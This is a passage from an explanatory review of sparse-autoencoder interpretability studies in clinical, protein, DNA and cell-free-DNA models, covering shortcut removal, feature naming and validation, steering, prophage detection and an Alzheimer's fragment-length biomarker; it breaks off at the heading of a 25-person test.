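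On MIMIC-IV, CAST beat ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four settings by small but statistically significant margins, though each result comes from a single training run. Deleting the artefacts from the text did almost as well as CAST in one setting and clearly worse in the others. CAST also beat two methods that use SAE features without subtracting them during fine-tuning.

F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of deaths the model flags. The gains in F1 look larger, but for Longformer at layer 11, most of the improvement came from the scale of the predicted probabilities. F1 rose from 0.176 to 0.279 when the models raised an alarm at a predicted risk of 50%, but only from 0.329 to 0.341 when Mu and Chen chose the best threshold for each model. GPT-4 scored 0.324 without any training on the task.

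CAST usually improved calibration, but calibration remained poor. About 3.6% of test-set patients died, so predicting a 3.6% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.035. The best CAST model scored 0.051, a worse result. Training had given each death about 26 times the weight of a survival, which inflates predicted risks. A correction like Platt scaling would probably fix much of the inflation.

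One control suggests that CAST's effect depends on which features it blocks. Blocking artefact features improved ClinicalBERT's predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

### Did the corrected model hold up on different notes?

The MIMIC-III notes are from 2001 to 2012 and use different templates and record software from the other collection, so they partially test whether CAST removed template shortcuts. Both collections come from the same hospital, so Mu and Chen don't call this a test of shifted data.

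The results don't show that CAST made the models more robust to new templates. Models corrected with CAST lost more accuracy on the older notes than ordinary models did in seven of eight comparisons across two SAE designs. They should have lost less if CAST had removed cues that stop working when templates change. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, the AUROC fell by 0.016 with CAST and 0.006 without it. The differences are small and could be chance, and CAST still had the higher AUROC in five of the eight comparisons. A convincing test would need notes from another hospital.

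### A template phrase with a clinical name

CAST also produces an audit trail showing which features contributed to each prediction. It estimates each contribution from gradients. On 30 notes, these estimates ranked features in nearly the same order as removing them one at a time did (rank correlation of 0.976).

The most influential features mostly have plausible names. Palliative care, metastatic cancer and acute kidney failure raise the predicted risk, and walking independently lowers it. But one is named "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and has a diagnosis code, even though its example passage doesn't mention the lungs. The passage lists a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, and looks like standard discharge advice about when to call the hospital. The appendix describes the feature only as worsening or new symptoms.

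One passage isn't enough to show what a feature responds to. But if the feature's other passages are similar, the model raises some patients' predicted risk because of template text, and the audit trail lists the reason as lung disease. A doctor checking for shortcuts would see a plausible clinical reason and look no further. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians still need to check the labels.

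### How researchers score and name features

Researchers usually call a feature interpretable if it responds to one recognisable thing and someone given the feature's name can predict where it is active. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports.

They computed the correlation between each feature and each of 14 labels, such as fluid around the lung. Dividing the absolute correlations by their total gives shares p, and the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p measures how widely the feature is spread across the labels. A feature with correlations of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 with three labels, and zero with the rest, has shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 and an entropy of 1.06. A feature equally correlated with four labels has an entropy of 2. The SAE features averaged 2.25, a modest improvement on 2.38 for the original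 embedding. These averages are equivalent to equal correlation with about 4.8 and 5.2 labels, respectively.

Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical model that reads images, to name the features. MedGemma was given 30 images on which a feature was active and described what they had in common. It then received the description with 30 active and 30 inactive images and had to identify the ones that matched, where guessing would be right half the time. Twenty-one distinct descriptions of SAE features reached at least 70%, compared with two for the original embedding, and the best reached 82%. The SAE's dictionary has 16 times as many entries as the embedding, so it had more chances to produce high scores. But the distribution of scores, which doesn't depend on the number of entries, also favoured the SAE.

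Several of the 21 descriptions mix a disease with equipment. One, a severe pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place", scored 73%. If the feature responded only to the tubes, MedGemma could still have matched the images by detecting tubes, so the score can't distinguish a disease feature from the drain shortcut. A better test would include images of pneumothorax without a drain and of drains without pneumothorax.

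Using one model for both naming and grading makes this worse, and no clinician checked the names. If MedGemma mislabels a drain as a sign of disease when it writes the description, it is likely to repeat the error when it grades, which will raise the score.

Other studies link features to something a person recorded or measured. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le et al.), a study from the pathology company PathAI, reports individual features that correlated strongly with counts of particular cells on tissue slides, such as plasma cells and lymphocytes. The researchers did not find such features in a model trained on ordinary photographs. A cell count is a much firmer basis for naming a feature than a model's description of a gallery of images, although a correlated feature could still respond to something that tends to accompany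 those cells.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used billing codes to label 8,617 MIMIC-IV hospital notes with one of 17 broad disease chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. Trained coders assign these codes after reading each note. The researchers searched 11 open Qwen and Gemma models for features that separate each chapter from the rest. At the best layer, the best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. An ordinary probe using the whole activation reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models.

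Even with expert labels, the features could be detecting note templates, because a heart ward and an orthopaedic ward may write their notes differently. Of the ten best features for each chapter, all were active on full notes, but only two to three were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical story, but the features might also respond to the ward's style. The best evidence against this comes from the Qwen models, where the features kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over chance on questions written by patients, which have no hospital template. Template cues could therefore account for at most part of that advantage.

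### Names that clinicians find convincing

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, did ask clinicians about feature names. They studied models that read 48 hours of intensive care measurements, about 135 variables such as blood pressure and lactate, and predict death, readmission or a long stay. An ordinary SAE tends to produce features for single moments, while a clinical problem develops over hours. Their version gives each feature a short list of variables and up to four time windows, with weights

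g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the centre of the window and σ its width. With a centre at hour 20 and a width of 3 hours, a measurement at hour 20 has a weight of 1, one at hour 23 has 0.61, and one at hour 29 has 0.01. One feature combines rising urea and creatinine with falling urine output, a recognisable picture of kidney failure.

A language model named the features from their variables and example patients, and four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the names. Average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, though the clinicians often disagreed with each other. Some of the lower ratings went to names that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for a feature whose variables couldn't distinguish one kind of shock from another.

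Names also affected how people judged explanations. Yeo and colleagues had a language model explain individual predictions using either named features or a list of important measurements. A language-model judge and a panel of clinicians both preferred the feature-based explanations for their reasoning and usefulness, but rated the two kinds about equally for faithfulness to the model. When the researchers removed the names, the features no longer clearly beat the list of measurements, so much of their appeal came from the wording that the labelling model had supplied.

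### Changing a feature and watching the output

A feature's name doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, so Yeo and colleagues removed features and measured how much the predicted risk of death changed. Removing the 26 features they had ranked as most important changed it by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 10 points when they removed 26 in random order from the same set of 64. The ranking therefore gives some information about which features drive the prediction. But the measure ignores whether the risk rose or fell, so it doesn't show that removing a feature named "kidney failure" lowers the predicted risk, as the name implies it should.

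They also replaced the measurements that were important according to the features. In four of the five models they examined, this changed predictions more than replacing the measurements chosen by standard attribution methods. In the fifth, it changed them much less (a score of 0.016 against 0.067 for a common gradient method), because that model's activations blend the variables together. The advantage over three other attribution methods persisted when they applied a dictionary learned on MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV patients. They included only MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards, to avoid counting the same patients twice.

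Vaidyanathan and colleagues predicted that steering a model toward the correct disease chapter would raise the probability of the correct answer. They built a steering direction for each chapter from the difference in average feature activations between its notes and all others, then added the correct chapter's direction while a model chose among the 17 chapters. The probability rose in all 11 models. In the Qwen models, it rose by 4 to 8 percentage points, and random directions of the same size had much less effect. In the Gemma models, it rose by at most 2 points. For two of them, the data were compatible with no effect, and for another, the smaller MedGemma, the correct chapter's direction did no better than random directions. The paper's claim that all 11 models use these concepts is too strong for the Gemma family.

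Steering also helped when three of the models wrote their own diagnoses, adding 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per 100 cases. These gains came from steering towards the correct chapter, which a real system wouldn't know, and steering towards the wrong one reduced accuracy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using the department as a guide, since a hospital knows where it has installed the software. That would deliberately build in a cue much like the template shortcut, and could make a wrong diagnosis more likely for a patient with a heart attack on an orthopaedic ward.

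### Known scanners and unknown shortcuts

Shortcuts are easier to find when researchers know what to look for. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) had pairs of images of the same prostate tissue from two scanning set-ups, so any feature that reliably differs between the two images of a pair must reflect the scanning process. The team trained a classifier to identify the set-up from SAE features, set the features with the largest weights to zero, and trained a second classifier on the remaining features to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

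This approach doesn't require naming the features, so it avoids names that are plausible but wrong. Witte et al. report that it improved predictions on images from other set-ups. The best number of features to remove depended on whether the test images came from the set-up used for training, and the features only partly separated scanner effects from biology. A hospital would therefore have to use its own images to decide how many features to remove. Le et al. found that PathAI's model became less sensitive to the scanner in its later layers, but Witte et al.'s results show that users can't assume the same of other pathology models.

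Removing a feature may also leave the shortcut in another form. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Goodfire removed the background direction from a model that classifies photographs of birds. After this kind of removal, a simple probe can stop finding the information, while a probe that also uses products of activation values can still recover it. Fel and colleagues propose penalising a model during training when its answer depends on an unwanted feature, so that it can represent a chest drain, for example, without using it to diagnose. They used an SAE to identify unwanted features automatically in a set of chest X-rays with a built-in shortcut. The penalised model reached ceiling accuracy even on the patient group with the lowest accuracy.

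Feature inspection is weakest when people can't see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes models that use signs of age, sex or race that people can't readily see in the images. In *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025), one of the two strongest shortcuts in breast MRI was the scanner's magnet strength, which affects the entire image, so a feature for it would not correspond to any visible mark. Someone looking at the images that most activate the feature might see only that many contain tumours and label it a tumour feature. Comparing the feature with the scanner records would expose the mistake, but only if the hospital had kept those records and thought to check them. A shortcut spread over hundreds of features would be even harder to notice, and SAEs differ in how reliably they recover the same features.

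None of these studies measured a patient outcome or a clinician's decision. Vaidyanathan and colleagues came closest to clinical judgement when they asked an orthopaedic resident and a medical student which of two answers to a health question they preferred, without telling them how the answers had been produced. The raters' choices matched a prediction based on feature activity in 56% of comparisons, which is compatible with chance, and in 76% of the quarter of comparisons where the activity differed most.

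## DNA and protein models: features that match known biology

Biologists have recorded where genes start and stop, which parts of a protein bind metals, and which stretches of bacterial DNA came from viruses. When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a feature in a DNA or protein model, researchers can often check it against these records position by position, instead of asking whether its name sounds plausible. For a model of clinical notes, there is no official list of the passages on which a feature should be active.

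Methods built for text also work on DNA and protein models because these models learn in much the same way as language models. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters for its amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and DNA as a string of letters for its bases, which come in four. ESM-2, a family of protein models, learned by predicting amino acids hidden at random, and Evo 2, a DNA model, learned by predicting the next base. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that a protein's sequence determines its structure, so a model can learn about structure from sequences alone.

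Records of short functional patterns in proteins are far from complete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one database listed only about 350 as of 2025, because identifying each pattern takes slow, laborious experiments. Models that have learned such patterns could help fill the gaps.

Researchers use features to rediscover known biology, annotate new sequences, and control what a model generates, and each use needs different evidence. For rediscovery, a feature only has to match existing records. For annotation, it has to be right where no records exist. For control, researchers have to show that changing the feature changes the output in the intended way.

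### Checking protein features against a database

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small, eight-million-parameter version of ESM-2. At each of the model's six layers, an SAE represented an activation of 320 numbers using a dictionary of 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein records. The concepts included binding sites and domains (distinct parts of a protein that often have their own function).

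The comparison used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled positions where the feature is active. F1 combines the two, so it is low for a feature that is active at only a few positions in a long domain, even if the feature is never active elsewhere. For example, one feature is active at only two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature is never active outside the domain, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore measured recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. The feature was active in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set, which raises its recall and F1 to 1. A high adjusted score shows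 that a feature identifies which proteins contain a domain, but not that it marks where the domain begins and ends.

Simon and Zou counted a match when F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons (the individual numbers in an activation). These counts overstate the SAE's advantage because its dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the layer has neurons. By proportion, 25% of features matched, compared with 14% of neurons.

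The range of concepts is better evidence, since features matched up to 143 concepts and neurons only 15. Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of the resulting features each matched a single kind of amino acid, but none matched the Swiss-Prot concepts. The matches in the real model therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, not just on a large dictionary and real protein sequences.

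A feature's matched label can still be too narrow. Three similar features all matched a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The highest-scoring feature was specific to that family, but the other two were also active on barrel structures in other proteins, so someone who read only the labels would describe those two wrongly.

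More than 80% of the features matched nothing in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features from the database records of proteins that activated them to different degrees. Claude then used each description to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins, and the median correlation with the real values was 0.72. But Claude could also read those proteins' records, and it didn't predict where in each protein the feature would activate. The correlation shows that the descriptions pick out roughly the right proteins, but not that they identify the right amino acids.

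Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also used Claude to label features. The labels included protein names, families and related pathways, according to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. IBM Think reports that the features corresponded to functions such as protein binding and metabolic activity. The MIT team also trained transcoders, a variant of SAEs that tracks how information changes as it passes through a model.

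Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found that ESM-2 combines generic features with features specific to one protein family. A generic feature, such as one for metal-binding sites, might help biologists understand a protein from a newly discovered family, but a feature that recognises one known family probably won't. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns that evolution has preserved rather than the physics of protein folding, so a feature can match a structure without explaining why the structure forms.

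### A missing database entry

When a feature is active where the database has no label, either the feature or the database could be wrong. One InterPLM feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The unlabelled protein's sequence around that position was much like those of the labelled proteins, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for it. Simon and Zou found a similar gap in the labels for peptidase S1, a domain in some enzymes that cut proteins.

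In both cases the feature exposed a real omission, but another database already had the information. In a third case, Simon and Zou used a feature active next to known binding sites in one bacterial enzyme to suggest where related enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Nobody had labelled those sites, so the finding would be new if it holds up, but the researchers say it needs further validation.

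*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* has a similar mix of results. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that vary in how much heat they can withstand. Features associated with heat resistance were active on known stabilising factors, such as disulfide bonds, and on amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. Because the features matched known factors, these amino acids are more credible candidates for an experiment. Experts still had to work out by hand what each feature meant.

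### Finding features in Evo 2 from known concepts

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, Nature, 2026) applied the same approach to Evo 2, a much larger model of DNA. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion bases, with no labels for genes or anything else, and can process a million bases at once.

The SAE was trained on layer 26 of the seven-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers. Goodfire chose this layer because it had the most interesting biological features in an initial inspection. The SAE represents the layer's 4,096 numbers per base using a dictionary of 32,768 features. During training, an average of 64 features were active per base across each batch of 16,384 bases.

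Half of the training activations came from complete genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. The other half came from gene-rich regions of 16 species whose cells have a nucleus, including yeast and humans. Goodfire wanted features specific to each group as well as features common to both. The mixed SAE produced at least one common feature, which is active on both bacterial genes and human coding regions, the DNA that specifies proteins.

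Naming a feature from its strongest examples is hard in DNA, because even a biologist can't read ten stretches of bases and say what they have in common. Brixi and colleagues therefore started from the concept and looked for its feature, a method they call contrastive feature search:

1. Choose a concept whose positions are known, such as coding regions.
2. Average each feature's activation over the labelled positions, and separately over unlabelled ones.
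3. Subtract the unlabelled average from the labelled average and pick the features with the largest differences.
4. Inspect those features and score the best candidate.

Suppose feature A has an average activation of 5.0 in coding regions and 4.9 elsewhere, while feature B averages 2.0 and 0.2. Feature B is the better candidate for a coding-region feature because its averages differ by 1.8. Feature A is more active in coding regions than B, but its averages differ by only 0.1, perhaps because it responds to any bacterial DNA.

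The researchers adapted the search to each concept. Human genes alternate between exons, which stay in the final RNA, and introns, which the cell cuts out. For these, each feature's score was

Σ f_i (4m_i − 3)

where f_i is the feature's activation at base i, and m_i is 1 if the base is in the labelled region and 0 if it isn't. Activation inside the region is multiplied by 1 and activation outside by −3, so the score is positive only if more than three-quarters of the total activation is inside. From the 20 highest-scoring features for each concept, the researchers chose one by eye for coding regions, introns, exon starts and exon ends.

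They then computed F1 scores for these features on 1,000 human genes. For exon starts, they decided to count the first 25 bases of an exon as correct after seeing where the feature tended to be active. Because this definition was partly fitted to the feature, a good score was easier to get. A stricter test would have fixed the number of bases beforehand.

The researchers looked for features whose activity along bacterial genes correlated with two common shapes in the resulting proteins, the coiled alpha helix and the flatter beta sheet, and found one for each. AlphaFold predicted these structures, so the features match another model's output rather than laboratory measurements.

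Brixi and colleagues found a more surprising feature by putting different mutations into human genes. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three bases, so deleting one base shifts all the later groups and usually ruins the protein. The researchers looked for features that responded to these shifts and to premature stop signals, but not to milder changes. They found three and studied one that is active just after the damaging mutation. Deleting a single base barely changes the DNA sequence, so the feature suggests that Evo 2 tracks the groups of three. This sensitivity would be useful for predicting which mutations cause disease, another task on which the researchers tested the model.

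These are selected successes, so they don't show how often the approach works. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports a more systematic comparison using human genome annotations. SAE features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than its raw embeddings in 42 of 55 concept evaluations. In 26 of those 42, or just under half of all the evaluations, the feature also matched its concept with an F1 above 0.7. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved the recovery of human features.

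### The tree of life in Evo 2's activations

Some of what Evo 2 has learned doesn't fit into single features. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) tests whether the model's activations reflect how closely species are related. The researchers used an evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 bacterial species, in which the distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them. That length is proportional to the number of differences in 120 genes.

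Closely related bacteria have similar genes, and similar inputs produce similar activations in almost any model. To reduce this effect, the researchers picked random regions of 4,000 bases separately for each species, so that they would rarely compare the same gene in two species. They averaged the activations at layer 24 over the last 2,000 bases of each region, by which point the model had processed enough DNA to infer the species. They then averaged across each species' regions to get one embedding per species.

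The embeddings lie on a curved surface (a manifold), where the straight-line distance between two points is shorter than the distance along the surface. The researchers therefore linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and added up the angles along the shortest path between species. If species A is 10 degrees from B and B is 10 degrees from C, the path from A to C through B is 20 degrees long, even if the direct angle is only 17. Path length rose in proportion to evolutionary distance except at the largest distances. Almost all of these involved Mycoplasmatales, an unusual order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

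The researchers also learned a ten-number summary of the embeddings in which similarity directly reflects evolutionary distance. The correlation between the two was 0.98 on the species used to learn the summary. It was about 0.9 when they held out whole branches of the evolutionary tree, which is good evidence that the summary isn't just memorised.

It is less clear that Evo 2 represents ancestry itself. Random sampling removes most shared genes, but related species also use particular bases and short combinations of bases at similar frequencies. Goodfire could predict the ten numbers with a correlation of about 0.9 from the frequencies of combinations of up to four bases, so Evo 2 may simply be detecting these frequencies. Biologists already knew that they follow ancestry, so the result is a rediscovery. Goodfire also needed the known tree to find the pattern, and it says that current SAEs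 capture such surfaces poorly. A list of SAE features could therefore leave out much of what a model represents.

### Annotating new DNA

Brixi and colleagues tested the exon and intron features on a gene from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. The features marked the gene's exons and introns. This is a fairly easy test, because the training data included the African elephant, a close relative. The researchers had also inferred the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's.

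Prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes, are harder to identify. The viruses they come from, called phages, are extremely diverse, and their DNA often decays into fragments after insertion. Conventional tools look mainly for similarity to known phage genes, so they may miss unfamiliar ones. Brixi and colleagues searched 100 genomes using labels from one such tool, geNomad, and selected feature f/19746. In the bacterium E. coli, this feature was active on annotated prophages, including a degraded one. It was also active on some regions that geNomad had not labelled but that contained genes typical of prophages.

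The feature also responds to CRISPR spacers, short pieces of foreign DNA, often from viruses, that bacteria store between repeated sequences. When the researchers scrambled the spacers, the feature's activity didn't change. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses rather than memorising viral sequences. That is plausible, but the result also means the feature can be strongly active on DNA that isn't viral, so its activity alone isn't proof of a virus.

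Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, independently tested the feature f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. Its reliability varied by genome. In some genomes it activated cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy throughout or activated in a few places unrelated to prophages.

To compare methods, Lindsey and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

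MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative calls, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and misses. A perfect detector scores 1, a random one about 0, and one that is always wrong −1. Suppose a genome has 1,000 segments, 50 of them in prophages, and a detector flags 40 of those 50 and 20 others. Its accuracy is 97%, but its MCC is 0.71. A detector that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate but useless, and researchers conventionally give it an MCC of 0.

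| Method | MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a conventional tool | 0.794 |
| PHASTER, a conventional tool | 0.786 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2 embeddings | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with 110 million parameters | 0.658 |
| Evo 2 feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

The feature did well for a single direction that the SAE had learned without phage labels, but someone who wants to find prophages would do better with geNomad. The researchers also had to adjust the scores from the feature and the DNA models to each genome, smooth them and discard short regions. Without these steps, the Evo 2 classifier's MCC was only 0.439, compared with 0.944 on separate fragments, half of them from phages. Prophages are much rarer in whole genomes, so more of the detections are false.

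Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the results may be uneven because Evo 2 learned too little about some groups of bacteria, or because it spreads the prophage signal over several features, only one of which has been identified. The second explanation fits the classifier's higher score, since the classifier can use the whole embedding.

The list of known prophages is also incomplete, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. At least two of the DNA models flagged 305 regions outside the known prophages, and the researchers reviewed the genes in all of them. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 possible ones. Another 113 had only weak signs of a phage, and the remaining 78 were other kinds of mobile DNA or unlikely to be phages. These regions came from many models, not from f/19746 alone, but they suggest that activity in an unlabelled region gives a biologist a reason to examine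 it, and that the result will usually be ambiguous.

Features can match biology well and still perform poorly on a practical task. In *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026) tried to remove false reports of insertions and deletions of at least 50 bases from DNA sequencing results. They trained their own SAE on Evo 2 and found a feature for deletions of Alu elements, a repeated sequence common in human DNA. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped known Alu elements.

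As a filter, however, the SAE features reached an F1 of only 91% to 92%. A simple classifier using 15 ordinary measurements reached 95.7%, and keeping every report gave 93.8%, so filtering with the features was worse than not filtering. This is probably because Evo 2 processes only the DNA sequence, which doesn't show how many sequenced fragments supported each report, one of the classifier's most useful measurements.

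### Controlling what a model generates

Simon and Zou tested steering on a simple pattern found in proteins like collagen, which have the amino acid glycine at every third position. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later, then increased features associated with the repeating pattern, but only at the visible glycine. The predicted probability of glycine also rose at the hidden position and, more weakly, at later repeats. Increasing features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the steered position.

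The experiment shows that ESM-2 uses these features in its predictions, which a database match can't show. But predicting one amino acid is a much smaller task than designing a useful protein. Simon and Zou point out that for more complex properties, it is hard even to tell whether steering has worked without disrupting something else.

Brixi and colleagues controlled the DNA that Evo 2 generated by selecting among its outputs, not by changing the model's features. They wanted DNA that would be open to the cell's machinery in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 generated many chunks of 128 bases, and two other models, Enformer and Borzoi, predicted which would be open. The researchers kept the chunks whose predictions best matched the intended pattern, had Evo 2 continue from them, and repeated the process. With at least 30 chunks per step, the predictions separated the intended open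 and closed regions with an AUROC of about 0.9.

That figure comes from the same two models that guided the search, so it could reflect their mistakes. The *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), adds that experiments validated patterns generated this way, which is much stronger evidence.

Goodfire argues that steering would be especially valuable for Evo 2 because researchers can't give it written instructions. They can still prompt such models with DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes doing this with Evo, the earlier series of models. Bacterial genes with related functions often sit next to each other, so a prompt containing one gene can lead the model to generate another with a related function.

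## An Alzheimer's blood test traced to DNA fragment length

Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain diseases, looked for a new marker of Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had a model that detected the disease from DNA in blood, but the company didn't know which signals the model used. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported that the model relied mostly on the lengths of the DNA fragments. The researchers then tested fragment length on its own in 25 people from another study.

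### DNA from dying cells

When cells die, they release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Half of it disappears in under two hours, according to the review *Cell-Free DNA As Peripheral Biomarker of Alzheimer’s Disease*, so a blood sample reflects recent cell death. The review also describes growing evidence that some of this DNA comes from the brain, which doctors can't easily sample directly.

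The pieces have characteristic lengths because cells wrap their DNA around spools of protein. About 147 base pairs (bp) wrap around each spool's core, and another protein holds about 20 more in place, as *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains. The spools protect the DNA from enzymes that cut it, so the most common length in blood plasma is about 167 bp. Tumours generally release shorter fragments, so researchers were already studying fragment length as a way to detect cancer.

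Cell-free DNA also carries methylation, small chemical tags (methyl groups) on the base cytosine. The tags affect which genes a cell uses without changing the DNA sequence. Their pattern differs between cell types, so it can indicate where a fragment came from. Earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, and Goodfire expected methylation to be the model's main signal.

### Pleiades and its Alzheimer's classifier

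Pleiades is Prima Mente's foundation model of human DNA and its methylation. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes of the model. Goodfire studied the largest, which has seven billion parameters. The model learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, mainly by predicting the next one. Each token represents either one base or a methyl group.

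Prima Mente trained a separate classifier to detect Alzheimer's, using Pleiades' embeddings of DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The samples contained more than 30 billion fragments, so the researchers kept only those from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. The classifier combines the fragment embeddings from each region into one, then combines the region embeddings into one per person.

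Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* gives this system's AUROC as 0.82. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports an 89% "success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, rising to 97% when the system is combined with protein markers such as p-tau217. GEN doesn't define success, so its figures can't be compared with the AUROC.

### Nine features that track length

Goodfire first trained probes on the last-layer Pleiades embeddings that the disease classifier takes as input. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately but recovered less about its position in the genome. The length result is unsurprising, since Pleiades processes each fragment base by base. The result shows that length can be read from the embeddings, but not that the classifier uses it.

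To find out what the classifier uses, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same layer and applied gradient attribution to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

This is good evidence that the predictions depend on something closely tied to length, though perhaps not on length itself. According to the review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), SAE features in biological models often capture part of a concept or a mixture of several, so researchers must interpret them from indirect evidence such as correlations. A feature that is active on short fragments might respond to a sequence pattern they tend to share rather than to their length. A more direct test would shorten the fragments in the input, keep their methylation and origin as similar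 as possible, and check whether the prediction changes.

Goodfire also used principal component analysis to compress each embedding to three numbers that preserve as much of the variation between embeddings as possible. When these numbers are plotted, fragments of increasing length trace a U-shaped curve. The researchers measured how sharply the curve bends at each length, and some lengths stood out, including 147 and 167 bp. They suggest that Pleiades uses extra capacity to represent these lengths, which might help a disease classifier.

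The geometry adds little to the case. Goodfire describes a curvature minimum around 167 bp in its results, but peaks at 147 and 167 bp in its discussion. Also, 167 bp is the most common fragment length in plasma, so a model trained on cell-free DNA might represent that length unusually well even if it had no connection with Alzheimer's.

### Replacing the model with 11 measurements

Distillation means building a simple model that does the job of a large one, usually by training it to copy the large model's outputs. Goodfire seems instead to have trained a logistic regression to predict people's diagnoses, using measurements suggested by its analysis of Pleiades and by cancer research. A good score would show that fragment length predicts the diagnosis, but not that Pleiades makes its predictions in the same way.

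The procedure had five steps:

1. Compute seven length metrics in each of 354 DNA regions linked to four cell types. The metrics include the median length and the share of fragments shorter than the core of a spool. This gives 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements.
2. Replace each value with its rank among the regions in the same person.
3. Draw 100 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the training group where some people appear more than once and others not at all. In each one, select the measurements that help separate patients from controls.
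4. Keep the measurements selected in at least 90 of the 100 samples. Eleven met this condition.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which has the same form as a probe, to the 11 measurements.

Ranking removes some differences between laboratories. Suppose three regions have median lengths of 160, 166 and 171 bp, giving ranks of 1, 2 and 3. If a laboratory's procedure shortens every fragment by 5 bp, the ranks stay the same. But if it shortens only the third region's fragments, by 10 bp, the ranks become 1, 3 and 2.

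The 90% rule protects against chance findings less than it might seem to, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 81 people. A measurement that differs by chance between patients and controls in that group will usually differ in the resamples too. For example, if the rule in each sample were a significance test at p < 0.05, about three of 2,478 useless measurements would pass the 90% rule on average. Some of the 11 measurements could therefore be chance findings, and testing whether the set as a whole works requires new people.

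### The test on 25 people

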